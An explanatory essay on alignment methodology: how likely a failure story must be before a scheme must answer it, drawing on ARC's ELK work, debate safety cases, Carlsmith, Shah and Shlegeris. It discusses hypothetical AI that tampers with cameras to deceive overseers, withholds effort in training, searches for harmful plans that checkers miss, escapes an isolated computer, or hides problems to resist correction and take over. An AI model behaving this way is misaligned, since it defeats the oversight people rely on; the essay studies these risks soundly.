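# How likely a failure story must be before an alignment scheme has to answer it

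## What is a failure story, and what does it mean to answer one?

An alignment scheme is a proposed way of training and using an artificial intelligence (AI) system so that it does roughly what its developers intend. Much of the research in AI alignment, the field that pursues this goal, consists of proposing and criticising such schemes. The most familiar scheme uses human feedback. People rate a system's outputs, and training adjusts the system towards outputs that rate well. In another scheme, called debate, two AI systems argue over an answer while a human judges.

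Researchers often criticise an alignment scheme by telling a failure story, a concrete account of how a system built under the scheme could end up causing serious harm. A good story specifies what the system would learn, why training would not correct it and how the harm would follow. Many stories end with an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction, which the researcher Paul Christiano calls egregious misalignment. Critics can think up a story against almost any scheme, and some are far-fetched. Anyone who proposes, funds or uses a scheme therefore has to decide how probable a story of catastrophic harm must be before they change, defend or abandon the scheme.

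### Why researchers test schemes on paper

When a failure already occurs in existing models, researchers can run experiments on it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that worked on sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), power seeking, and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The agents proposed 1,601 methods and could test them on models that had these failures.

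In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered a different situation, in which AI systems have overtaken the people who check their work. They feared that a scheme might work well up to human level and break down soon afterwards, leaving no time to invent another, and they could not count on a clear warning beforehand. Holden Karnofsky added in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that a successful deception looks like the truth from outside, so experiments may not distinguish the two.

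Testing an idea on paper is also fast, because a researcher can reject it on the day she thinks of a way for it to fail, without waiting for a training run. But paper tests use simplified pictures of how an AI works, and a scheme can fail in ways that nobody pictured. Christiano and colleagues claim only that a scheme that survives on paper is ready for practical testing.

### The vault and its cameras

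The standard example comes from the same report. A building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery, protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to run the machinery, so an AI system runs it for her. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate predicted footage, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage rates well.

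In the failure story, many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some may swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. The predicted footage then looks as good as footage of a successful defence and gets the same rating, so the search doesn't favour the real defence. The owner still sees a diamond on screen after hers is gone. This can happen even if the AI has no wish to rob her, because the search selects for footage that people like.

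Christiano and colleagues considered two obvious fixes. The owner could add more cameras, which might help for a while, but sufficiently sophisticated plans could defeat those too, and she would have to keep adding defenses against her own security system. She could also refuse to use this kind of AI, but if it works very well, someone else may deploy it despite the risk. The researchers preferred to ask the AI what had happened. A predictor that correctly forecasts the footage after a break-in must somehow represent the tampering, or its forecast would be wrong. They therefore added a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is their name for the problem of getting the reporter to base its answers on what the predictor has computed.

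### One round of the builder-breaker game

To test ways of training the reporter, Christiano and colleagues play a game in which a builder proposes a scheme and a breaker looks for a case that defeats it.

The builder starts with the natural proposal of training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI runs the vault, so any tampering it attempts is obvious, and people label what happened. The builder hopes a reporter that answers these easy cases well will also answer the hard ones truthfully.

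The breaker replies with a test case, a hypothetical world in which the proposal might fail. In this world, the predictor and humans both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities, but their nets differ. The human net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack", while the predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what matter is there.

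Next the builder describes how they want the reporter to behave in that world. It should work out where the diamond is from the predictor's variables and set the human variable to match. Christiano and colleagues call such a reporter the direct translator.

The breaker then describes a bad reporter, the human simulator, that the same training could produce. It takes the predicted footage and answers with what a person would conclude from watching it. On the training data, where people can see everything that matters, it gives the same answers as the direct translator and scores equally well. If the human labellers make mistakes, it scores better because it reproduces them. The two reporters give different answers when the vault's AI finds a plan that fools people, and the human simulator then reports that all is well.

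Finally, the builder can argue that the breaker's case is implausible. They can ask for more detail and look for contradictions, or argue that training would find the direct translator after all. One objection is that no real neural network reasons with a single tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues answered that real networks probably do something similar some of the time, and that a scheme able to handle a messy predictor should also handle a simple one. They also accepted any case that is logically and physically possible, however unlikely. Here the breaker wins, so the builder has to find a new proposal. If the builder had won, the breaker would have looked for a new test case.

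To win, a breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it had the information to answer correctly. The breaker does not have to show that training would produce the bad reporter. In the vault round, nobody knew which of the two reporters training would find, and Christiano and colleagues considered that uncertainty enough reason to reject the proposal. The human simulator counterexample therefore shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged this in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to play, writing that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

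The contest offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every known counterexample, or that came with an argument that some features of those counterexamples were impossible or inconsistent with one another. A proposal could qualify without solving the problem if it forced the breaker to think of a new counterexample. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round, and $70,000 in prizes for eight of them.

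### Three ways to answer a story

A builder can answer a failure story by changing the scheme so the story no longer applies, showing that the story is incoherent, or stating an assumption that rules it out.

In the vault example, one simple change to the scheme is to have a trusted person run the machinery by hand, try to fool the observers, and then label the footage herself. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and she exploits the ninth. The observers may check only other flaws and conclude that nobody touched the camera. If they do, a reporter that imitates them gives wrong answers in training, and the direct translator scores better.

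The breaker might next propose a reporter that draws every conclusion a human could draw from the footage, and so checks all hundred flaws. That story is incoherent as it stands, because perfect inference in a net of that kind is computationally intractable, so no training run could produce it. But this answer achieves very little here, because Christiano and colleagues replace the perfect reasoner with one that does the best inference it can. The new reporter errs in training only where the predictor itself has missed the operator's trick. The direct translator errs there too, so the training data again favour neither. The two reporters differ later, when the vault's AI exploits, say, a fact about transistors that no human knows.

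Debate offers a better example of an assumption than the vault does. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside the company will not sabotage that research. One failure story for this argument is exploration hacking, in which a debater never tries certain winning moves during training, so training never reinforces them. The argument assumes that this does not happen. Buhl and colleagues list ideas for checking the assumption but say they do not yet know how to guarantee it. Making the assumption does not make the story less likely, so anyone who wants to use the scheme has to find out whether the assumption holds.

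A single answer can mix these methods. In earlier forms of debate, a dishonest debater could split an easy question into parts so hard that neither side could find the flaw. This weakness, known as obfuscated arguments, had turned up in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules. One debater, the prover, breaks the question into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover must then point to a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover cannot do this on average, and the estimator wins.

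The new rules require stability, meaning that a correct argument must not hinge on tiny changes in those probabilities. Where stability fails, the protocol is less useful because it rejects some true claims, but it still lets no false claim through. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, and its main theorem contained an error that three of the paper's authors found and fixed.

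### Which probability is in question

When someone gives the human simulator story a one percent chance, the number could mean several things. The relevant probability for a scheme is P(F | C), where C is the event that developers use the scheme on a system of some stated capability, and F is the event that the story comes true. The condition has to include capability because the human simulator does no harm while people can see everything in the vault. The same story might therefore have a probability near zero for a weak system and a large one for a system far more capable than its supervisors.

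The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a worked estimate of this kind in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He asked how likely it is that a model would behave well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power later. He assumed a goal-directed model that was aware of its own situation, somewhat better than humans, and trained by baseline methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. He put the chance at about 25%, as a subjective judgment meant to sharpen debate. This estimate covers only part of a failure story, since a model that schemes may still fail to do serious harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) uses a narrower condition and considers the chance that an AI will scheme given that it can.

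Whether such systems will exist at all is a separate question, and Carlsmith treated it as one in an earlier work, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Its first premise is that by 2070 it will become possible and financially feasible to build AI systems with advanced capabilities and the ability to plan. Such forecasts depend a lot on how the question is worded. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap.

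An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that developers build such systems by some date, a 20% chance that they use this particular scheme if they do, and a 1% chance that the story then comes true. The chance of all three is 0.1%, ten times lower than 1% because the forecaster doubts that anyone will build the system and choose the scheme. A developer who already has the system and is choosing a scheme now still faces a 1% risk if they use this one.

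The overall chance of an AI catastrophe is yet another quantity. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round, and a mean of 50.5% for the self-selected audience at a Harvard event, who answered nearly the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a much lower threshold of harm, and its median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050.

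These figures all combine every developer, scheme and route to harm, and they already allow for the chance that nobody builds the dangerous system. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. A reader cannot work out from his statement, or from any of the survey numbers, how likely a reporter trained on easy questions is to become a human simulator.

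### Three decisions a story can bear on

A failure story can bear on whether researchers keep an idea on their list, whether a developer trains a system with that idea, and whether the developer deploys the system. Whether the story should stop any of these steps is a separate question.

ARC designed its game to help choose which ideas to research. Karnofsky worried that alignment theorists get so little feedback that they can spend years on work that only looks like progress. Quick rejections give them at least some feedback. A mistaken rejection does little harm, because anyone can pick the idea up again.

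Training a system takes money and computing power, but it can also produce evidence about the story. For example, Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward does not drop much, that is some evidence that it was not holding back in training. The human simulator is harder to detect this way because it matches the honest reporter on every question whose answer people can check.

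At deployment, a story's probability depends on the setting as well as the training. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a research agent that works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours at a time before the developers reset it. They argue that a small share of bad outputs could not do unacceptable damage there. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nearest thing in it to a breaker's story is a defeater, a doubt that would undo one of the case's claims if true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) requires the team to dismiss every potential defeater or accept it as a residual doubt before the case is complete. If the argument still does not hold, the developer has to modify the system or, if it is already in use, take it offline. The builder in ARC's game cannot accept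 a residual doubt and must either defeat the story or propose something else.

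## Did the authors of the method set a minimum probability?

When Christiano and his colleagues at ARC set out the method, they put no number on the per-story bar, the lowest probability at which a builder must answer a single failure story. They ask instead whether the story is coherent.

### A story counts if nothing contradicts it

Christiano described the method in 2021, some months before the vault report. He wanted training algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment, and he called a story plausible if he saw no contradiction between it and what he knew about the real world. He started with the simplest scheme, which the vault uses, and told a story in which a plan fools the cameras. He thought this failure was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain and perhaps a long way off. He didn't use that estimate to judge the scheme.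 He saw no such contradiction, so he put the scheme aside and looked for a better one.

Christiano and colleagues were blunter in the ELK report. If a predictor happens to reason with a Bayes net, the scheme must not fail, "regardless of how likely that is". In a footnote, they say they are open to "weird" counterexamples that seem plausible but unlikely. Two opposite stories can both be plausible in this sense. For instance, they found it plausible that AI systems will think in ways people find familiar, but they didn't know enough to be confident of it, so a builder could not rely on it.

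The builder also loses when nobody knows whether the breaker's story is true, as in the vault round. One proposal for the vault had AI assistants teach people what the vault's AI knows, so that human labellers would catch its tricks. The breaker replied that gradient descent, the procedure that fits a network to its data, might reach some knowledge with far less computation than any process people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that also explains why each protein folds as it does. Developers then couldn't afford to train good enough assistants. Christiano and colleagues claimed only that this looked plausible on the surface. A builder might yet show that people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can. Until then, the breaker can answer "no" every time the builder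 asks whether some experiment would have taught people the missing fact, and the builder has to find a contradiction in the answers.

Likelihood does matter in judging what training tends to produce. A reporter could answer correctly in every year except 2022, when it says "banana". Christiano and colleagues set such stories aside because they thought realistic regularisation, which steers training away from needlessly odd solutions, would prevent them. The Alignment Research Center allowed a similar defence in its prize contest, where a builder could argue that gaming the training objective "isn't a realistic thing for the model to learn". The breaker may choose any way for the predictor to think, however strange, but the two sides can still argue about which reporter training would then produce.

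### A story refuted and repaired

Christiano's third example was imitative generalisation. Ordinary training searches among models that no person can read and keeps one that predicts the data well. Imitative generalisation instead searches among models that a person can understand, perhaps with AI help, and favours one that she finds plausible and that lets her predict the data. In the vault example, the winning model should let the owner predict the footage and work out whether someone has tampered with the camera.

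The trade-off fits in one line. If z is a candidate model and D is the data, the search looks for the z with the highest value of

log P(z) + log P(D | z),

where P(z) is how probable the person finds z before she sees the data.

In Christiano's failure story, the AI learns to model the world atom by atom and predicts everything else, including people, by simulating atoms. The dataset sits on a computer, which is also made of atoms, so the AI can read the next pixel off the simulated computer. It never has to learn which atoms make up a diamond. A person who wants to predict the footage equally well needs all the atomic facts too. If the search considers adding high-level facts, such as which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, the second term stays the same, because the atomic facts already predict the footage. The first term falls, because adding claims makes the whole set less probable.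 If the extra facts make the model a thousand times less probable to the person, its score drops by log 1,000. The search therefore leaves them out, and the owner can predict every pixel without knowing whether she still has a diamond.

Christiano then looked for a contradiction in the story and found one, because a computer can't run a detailed atomic simulation of a world that contains that same computer. So for the moment, the story did not rule out the scheme.

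Christiano then repaired the story. An AI has to reason about some of the world in rough, high-level terms, but those terms could still be finer-grained than human ones, or alien. They would predict the data, and adding a translation into human terms would again reduce plausibility without improving the predictions. He allowed that further detail might expose another contradiction, but he had thought about the story enough to judge it "probably something that could actually happen", and he went back to improving or replacing the scheme.

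The word "probably" in that verdict applies to whether the failure is possible. Someone can be 90% sure that an event could happen and still think it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Christiano called this story more exotic than his others and said he included it partly to show how far he would stretch the word "plausible". It was still influential. Christiano and colleagues built much of the ELK report around a closely related story, in which the model that predicts best has no variable for anything like a diamond.

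### Throwing out a story by naming an assumption

A builder can't defeat a story by calling it absurd. But Christiano does sometimes drop a story because it conflicts with a stated assumption. When every scheme he knows looks doomed and he has no new idea, he adds detail to the stories and checks whether they are inconsistent or contradict anything he knows about the world. If they do, he may add an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible. He then drops every story that violates that assumption, along with any he now sees are inconsistent.

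Christiano's example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds roughly that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain lasting influence, people with similar resources can do too. A builder who adopts it doesn't have to answer a story in which an AI wins by releasing a plague that only people can catch. Christiano wants anyone who dismisses a story this way to state the assumption concretely and explain why the unrealistic part of the story excuses the failure.

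This demand lets others check the dismissal. Critics can't test a bare claim that the atomic story is far-fetched. If the builder instead assumes that networks describe the world in terms people can learn, critics can look for networks that don't, and they can see which other stories the assumption rules out. The builder still needs some confidence that the assumption is true, but Christiano doesn't say how much. That leaves open how likely the assumption must be, even though it may rule out many stories at once.

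Christiano and colleagues also set stories aside for convenience. They assumed that the people labelling the training data make no mistakes, although mistakes would favour the human simulator. They thought developers could probably make errors rare, and that a method that worked without errors would probably tolerate a few. They also assumed that debate and similar techniques work as intended, though they said these might not. They made both assumptions to focus on the obstacle that would remain even if everything else went well, without claiming that the failures they set aside were too improbable to matter. Anyone who used the resulting scheme would have to return to those failures.

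### Why Christiano set the bar so low

Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change with scale. Christiano wanted a scheme that would work however those facts turn out, so that he wouldn't have to predict them. Setting a low bar for failure stories also makes research faster, because it is easier to think of one way an algorithm can fail than to work out how it usually behaves. It also lets him work with simple or extreme cases, since a scheme that should always work should work in those too.

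Theoretical computer scientists work in much the same way. To attack an algorithm that runs on networks of points, a theorist might try one with two dense clusters and only two links between them, without asking how often such a network turns up. Early cryptographers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. Christiano conceded that his own method differs because nobody can write down everything in a story about the world, as a theorist can with the points and links in a network.

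Setting the bar for failure stories this low is only useful if some scheme can still avoid them. Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible, since any algorithm will surely fail under some conditions. In 2021 he guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a scheme for which nobody could come up with a plausible failure story. He said his optimism came from a "soup" of intuitions and thought it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. If the search failed, he expected to find simple cases in which misalignment seems inevitable, and he would also have counted an explanation of why no scheme works as a victory.

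That result would be less useful to a developer. Christiano guessed there was at least a 50% chance that researchers would find no scheme that passes. In that case, the test would reject every scheme the developer could use, so it would not help the developer choose between them.

He also did not treat a pass as proof of safety. At best, he expected some convincing arguments and several years in which people had tried and failed to find a failure story. Experiments could still turn up failures nobody had foreseen, and he thought there would eventually be far more practical work than theory.

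### Rohin Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher summarising the method for his newsletter, liked the habit of keeping a specific algorithm in mind, but he couldn't see what stops the breaker from winning every round. He thought the core reason for worry is that developers can't fully control which patterns of thought training produces or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances, and a breaker could say this about any scheme.

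Christiano replied that a story has to end with something bad happening. A breaker could start from a trivial story in which the algorithm fails and people die, then add detail to see whether it remains plausible. He would first say what kind of model the training had produced, then try to refute the story by showing that some other model does better in training or is easier to learn.

Shah then gave a version that ends in an unsafe action. Developers train a model for some task but overlook a circumstance C. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered and fails in C. When C happens, the model does something unsafe. Shah assumed that the model can take a wide enough range of actions to do harm. Developers can consider more circumstances, with help from AI assistants, but they will always miss some. Only a proof that held in every circumstance would rule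 the story out, and Shah thought such a proof close to impossible.

He did not claim that his story was probable. He also couldn't say what C and H would be when AI assistants help the overseers, since the overseers could presumably think of anything he could and so would not have overlooked it. Yet the story contradicts nothing he knows about the world, so it passes Christiano's test. It also applies to every scheme with a capable enough model, so no such scheme can win if a breaker may use it.

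Christiano agreed that he starts from something like Shah's story, then asks what it is about H and C that leads the model to kill people. He also agreed that deciding when a story has enough detail takes discretion. Trivial stories are certainly plausible, so he has to ask for more than that. But he can't demand a complete description of the model, because a breaker would never finish specifying a billion parameters. Instead, he may ask for more detail on any point, but only a bounded number of times before he has to admit that the story seems plausible enough. Shah answered that he couldn't yet replicate Christiano's intuitions on this part, which he meant as a comment on his own ability and not on the method.

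Christiano concedes in his reply that the written test doesn't settle which stories count. Shah's story passes the test, but Christiano disregards it until someone adds detail. How much detail is enough depends on a researcher's experience, so two careful people could judge the same scheme differently. The atomic story shows how much the stopping point matters. If Christiano had stopped one step earlier, he would have sent imitative generalisation back for revision because of an impossible story. If he had gone one step further, he might have found a flaw in the repaired version too.

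Requiring detail also tends to make failure stories less probable, because each detail a breaker adds either lowers a story's probability or leaves it unchanged. The general claim that some overlooked circumstance breaks the scheme is more probable than any one account of which circumstance and how. Christiano's method makes the builder answer only the specific accounts, with good reason, since a builder can change a scheme to deal with a specific flaw but can do nothing useful about an unnamed one. But a scheme can survive every specific story and still have a substantial chance of failing in a way that nobody described.

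Some later rules from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reduce the need for shared intuition. Christiano and colleagues held that it should always be possible to make a vague counterexample more precise on request, and took any failure to do so as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far. For its contest, ARC listed the features that a proposal had to cope with, including tampering that no later action reveals and a human picture of the world arbitrarily simpler than the predictor's. The organisers still warned that the rules "aren't fully precise" and awarded the prizes at their own discretion.

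### What Christiano and ARC have said since

ARC still described the same rule on its website in September 2025. It was unsatisfied with an algorithm if its researchers could see "any plausible story" about how the algorithm eventually breaks down. ARC acknowledged that, under this rule, researchers may completely miss schemes that work by exploiting some structure in realistic models.

In an October 2024 overview of its research, ARC gave a slightly narrower version. When a scheme's success depends on an unknown fact, such as how advanced systems generalise, ARC's researchers try to assume the worst instead of extrapolating from present systems. They also hoped to select models for which they "cannot explain why they would ever behave catastrophically, even hypothetically". This is close to Christiano's 2021 test, with an automated search for explanations in place of a person telling stories.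 Such a search would miss a failure that has no explanation, which bears on Shah's objection. ARC therefore needs every possible behaviour of a model to have an explanation, which it calls the no-coincidence principle, and it acknowledged that counterexamples to this principle could block its approach.

A 2026 account by a researcher at ARC, who stresses that he doesn't speak for the whole organisation, does use a probability. He describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train it until the estimate is "acceptably small", but he doesn't say how small that is. The limit would apply to the whole model's catastrophic behaviour, so it wouldn't tell a builder which individual failure stories to answer.

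He treats awkward possibilities much as the ELK report did. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does with its inputs. If a neural network's weights were scrambled like this, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless. He doesn't dismiss this case as unlikely. Instead, ARC plans to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms. Training has shaped a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, but he does assume that nothing has shaped data about the outside world that way. ARC is therefore willing to learn about the world from samples, but not to trust samples of the model's behaviour.

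In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. He gives a coherent story of how that could happen. Training that punishes bad behaviour may produce an AI that tries to avoid punishment, and a powerful AI of that kind would have reason to stop people from noticing the problem and regaining control.

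By Christiano's 2021 test, that story is enough to require changes to these methods. Yet he puts a 70–80% chance on the methods not breaking down, although he thinks a takeover could still happen because developers apply them badly. He thinks it makes sense for many people to work on them, and he describes ARC's approach as the most promising single backup plan, with about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. So a scheme can fail his test even if he thinks it will more likely than not hold up in principle.

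## How does a low bar differ from a worst-case standard?

Under Christiano's test, a scheme must be revised if there is any coherent story in which it fails, however unlikely. A developer could instead set a low bar for each story, say 1%, and ignore any story less likely than that. Both rules require an answer to Christiano's story about how existing alignment and control methods fail, since he thinks there is a 20–30% chance that those methods break down. Only Christiano's test requires an answer to a coherent story with a one-in-a-million chance. Neither rule directly limits the total chance that the scheme fails, which is what matters to the people affected.

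### Three standards

As before, C is the event that developers use the scheme on a system of some stated capability. Fᵢ is the event that failure story i comes true, and F is the event that the scheme fails catastrophically in any way, including ways nobody has described.

The worst-case standard allows no failure in any coherent scenario that fits the stated assumptions. If A is the event that all those assumptions hold and F is the event that the scheme fails, the standard requires that F and A never occur together.

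A per-story bar of e requires the builder to answer every failure story with a probability of at least e. Once the builder has done so, P(Fᵢ | C) < e for every unanswered story.

A risk budget of d requires that P(F | C) ≤ d.

If a scheme stays within a 1% risk budget, no single failure story can be more than 1% likely, because each story is only one of the ways the scheme could fail. But a scheme can far exceed that budget even if no story is more than 1% likely.

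The worst-case standard doesn't use probabilities, but a scheme that meets it can still fail if one of its assumptions is false. This is its only source of risk, so P(F | C) ≤ P(not A | C). A scheme that relies on three assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, can meet the standard and still have up to a 15% chance of failing. So a scheme that passes ARC's coherence test can still exceed a risk budget if its assumptions aren't likely enough.

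### Forty small stories

Suppose a developer uses a 1% bar and critics have told forty stories against the scheme, each with a 0.5% chance of coming true. The bar allows the developer to ignore all forty. If the stories are independent, the chance that none comes true is 0.995^40, or about 0.82, so the scheme has about an 18% chance of failing.

The same arithmetic applies to web services. The essay *Tail Scale* describes a request that needs answers from many services, each of which is slow one time in a hundred. If the request calls N services and each is slow with probability w, the chance of at least one slow answer is 1 − (1 − w)^N. With eighteen calls this is about one in six, and with forty it is about one in three. Engineers who check each service's chart separately see no problem.

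A developer with a risk budget can calculate the bar from it. If n stories remain, their combined probability can't exceed n times the bar, however the stories are related. To keep forty stories within 1%, each has to stay below 0.025%. But nobody knows n. If critics think of forty more stories, the developer has to halve the bar, and some stories that fell below the old bar now need an answer. Shah's overlooked circumstance would never appear on the list, so the developer also has to reserve part of the budget for failures that nobody has described.

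The 18% figure assumes the stories are independent, but real stories often share causes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that training produces a deceptive model. If it does, each of the forty stories describes a different way that model could do harm and has a 10% chance of coming true. If it doesn't, none of them can happen. Each story still has a probability of 0.5%, but the chance that at least one comes true is now at most 5%.

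| How the forty stories relate | Chance that at least one comes true | The same chance after the developer answers one story |
|---|---|---|
| All come true together or none does | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All depend on one cause, as above | 4.93% | 4.92% |
| Independent | 18.2% | 17.8% |
| No two can come true together | 20% | 19.5% |

Correlation between stories lowers the total, but it also makes answering them one at a time less useful. In the second row, a deceptive model that can't use the first route almost certainly finds another among the remaining thirty-nine. The developer needs to deal with the deception itself. Its probability is 5%, well above the bar, although no single story exceeds 0.5%.

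Correlation has the opposite effect on safeguards, because a catastrophe requires only one failure story to come true but requires every redundant safeguard to fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as one safeguard alone. Dung and Mai also compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions.

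Someone who estimates a story's probability by multiplying the failure rates of safeguards that share a weakness can place it far below the bar when it belongs well above. Dung and Mai would often rather have researchers work on a technique that fails more often but in different conditions. Suppose the first safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, lowers the risk to 3%. Adding one that fails only 10% of the time, but always alongside the first, leaves the risk at 10%.

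### One story told ten ways

Another weakness of a per-story bar is that its result depends on how the critic divides up the stories. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team that labels an AI's training data and poisons it. Shlegeris doesn't think this is very likely, but one reader pointed out that the data could also be poisoned by a disgruntled employee, a foreign state, a criminal group, internet trolls, a software bug or an intern who makes a mistake.

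Suppose the chance that corrupted training data leads to catastrophe is 3%. With a 1% bar, the developer has to answer that failure story. But a critic could instead tell a separate story for each of ten possible culprits, such as a rival company, a bribed contractor or a hacked supplier. If the 3% divides evenly, each story has a 0.3% chance, so the developer may ignore all ten even though the total risk is still 3%.

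This can happen even when everyone is honest. Christiano asks breakers for detailed failure stories, and adding detail tends to make a story less probable. If a developer asks for the same detail and also sets a minimum probability for each story, critics who work more carefully become easier to dismiss.

The remedy is to apply the bar to classes of stories. The chance that some culprit corrupts the data is 3% whether the critic names one culprit or ten, so splitting the story further doesn't change whether it meets the bar. A builder can still ask for a detailed version to check that the story is coherent, then estimate the probability of its whole class.

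Someone then has to decide how wide each class should be. If every story falls into one class, "the scheme fails", the bar becomes a limit on the total risk of failure. That standard is sound, but the builder can't use it to decide what to fix. A more useful rule is to group stories that a single change would address. Strict checks on every edit to the training data would deal with most of the ten culprits, so those stories belong together. In the vault, a plan that exploits the ninth software flaw in the camera belongs with plans that exploit the other ninety-nine. Grouping stories this way also limits the total risk. If eight classes cover all the stories and each has a probability below 1%, the combined risk is below 8%.

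### An AI that looks for the gap

Shlegeris wrote his post because he thought people gave several different reasons for assuming the worst and often confused them. He lists six, the first of which applies when an opponent is searching for whatever will go wrong. For example, if ten smart people checked a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps, he expects the AI would come up with a harmful action that they missed.

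For example, using invented numbers, suppose that one harmful plan in 10,000 would get past the checkers. A harmful plan that a model proposes by accident then has a 0.01% chance of getting through. But a misaligned AI that can predict what the checkers will notice can consider 50,000 harmful plans and submit one that it expects to pass. If each plan's chance of passing is independent of the others, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of the 50,000 would pass.

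Better checks help little at first. If the developer halves the share of plans that get through, to one in 20,000, the AI still finds a plan that does 92% of the time. Cutting that chance to 1% requires reducing the share to about one in five million. This is why Shlegeris rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because few of the possible actions would be devastating. He also thinks that developers who block some of a misaligned AI's strategies but leave others open have made very little progress.

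So here Shlegeris wants systems that people can strongly argue are infallible, which is close to a worst-case standard. He would change his mind if someone showed that no opponent is selecting the actions, that no harmful action would get through, or that any that would are too hard for the opponent to find. The last condition makes the standard depend on the AI's abilities. For example, Shlegeris puts less weight than the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky does on an AI becoming so capable during training that it uses unknown physics to escape from an isolated computer. The standard also depends on what the AI knows about the checks. If it can't predict what the checkers will notice, it has to try its plans on the real checkers, and its first attempt will almost certainly expose it. A developer who relies on this has to keep the AI from learning how the checks work.

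A reader defending Yudkowsky's attitude argued that security thinking requires people to allow for an intelligent agent who may turn up and make an unlikely event likely, but not to assume the worst. That fits a low probability bar for each failure story quite well, provided the probability estimate already accounts for such an agent searching for ways to cause failure.

### Training isn't looking for a bad model

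Shlegeris's main distinction is between the AI and the process that produces it. A misaligned AI tries to get past its overseers, but it can only do that if it gets trained, and gradient descent is not trying to produce a misaligned AI. If rare models exist that could pass through training and then kill everyone, he argues, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all".

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the models that training might produce would scheme and pass every test. The number of possible models is astronomically large, so the number of schemers is too. But a developer who trains one model has only a 0.1% chance of getting a schemer. If half of the possible models were schemers, the chance would be 50%. Shlegeris's second reason for pessimism is that the share may be high. He cites an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that more training paths lead to a deceptive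 model than to a reliably aligned one. This is a claim about likelihood, and if it's true, the failure story is likely enough to exceed any low bar, so an alignment scheme would have to answer it even without a worst-case standard.

Most stories about deceptive AI contain both steps. Let M be the event that training produces a misaligned model, and G the event that this model finds a way past the checks. The probability of the story is

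P(M | C) × P(G | M, C).

With the numbers above, the first factor is 0.1% and the second is 99.3%, so the chance of disaster is about one in 1,000. Someone who treats both steps as accidents multiplies 0.1% by 0.01% and gets one in ten million. Someone who treats both steps as the work of an opponent concludes that disaster is almost certain. All three estimators agree about how common schemers are and how good the checks are, and disagree only about which steps are the work of an opponent. Shlegeris admits that he made this sort of mistake until shortly before he wrote the post.

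Christiano and colleagues reject a scheme if training might produce a human simulator, however rarely. Shlegeris's distinction doesn't support this rule as a judgement about risk, because nothing in training searches for a human simulator. Any justification for this strictness has to come from another of Shlegeris's reasons.

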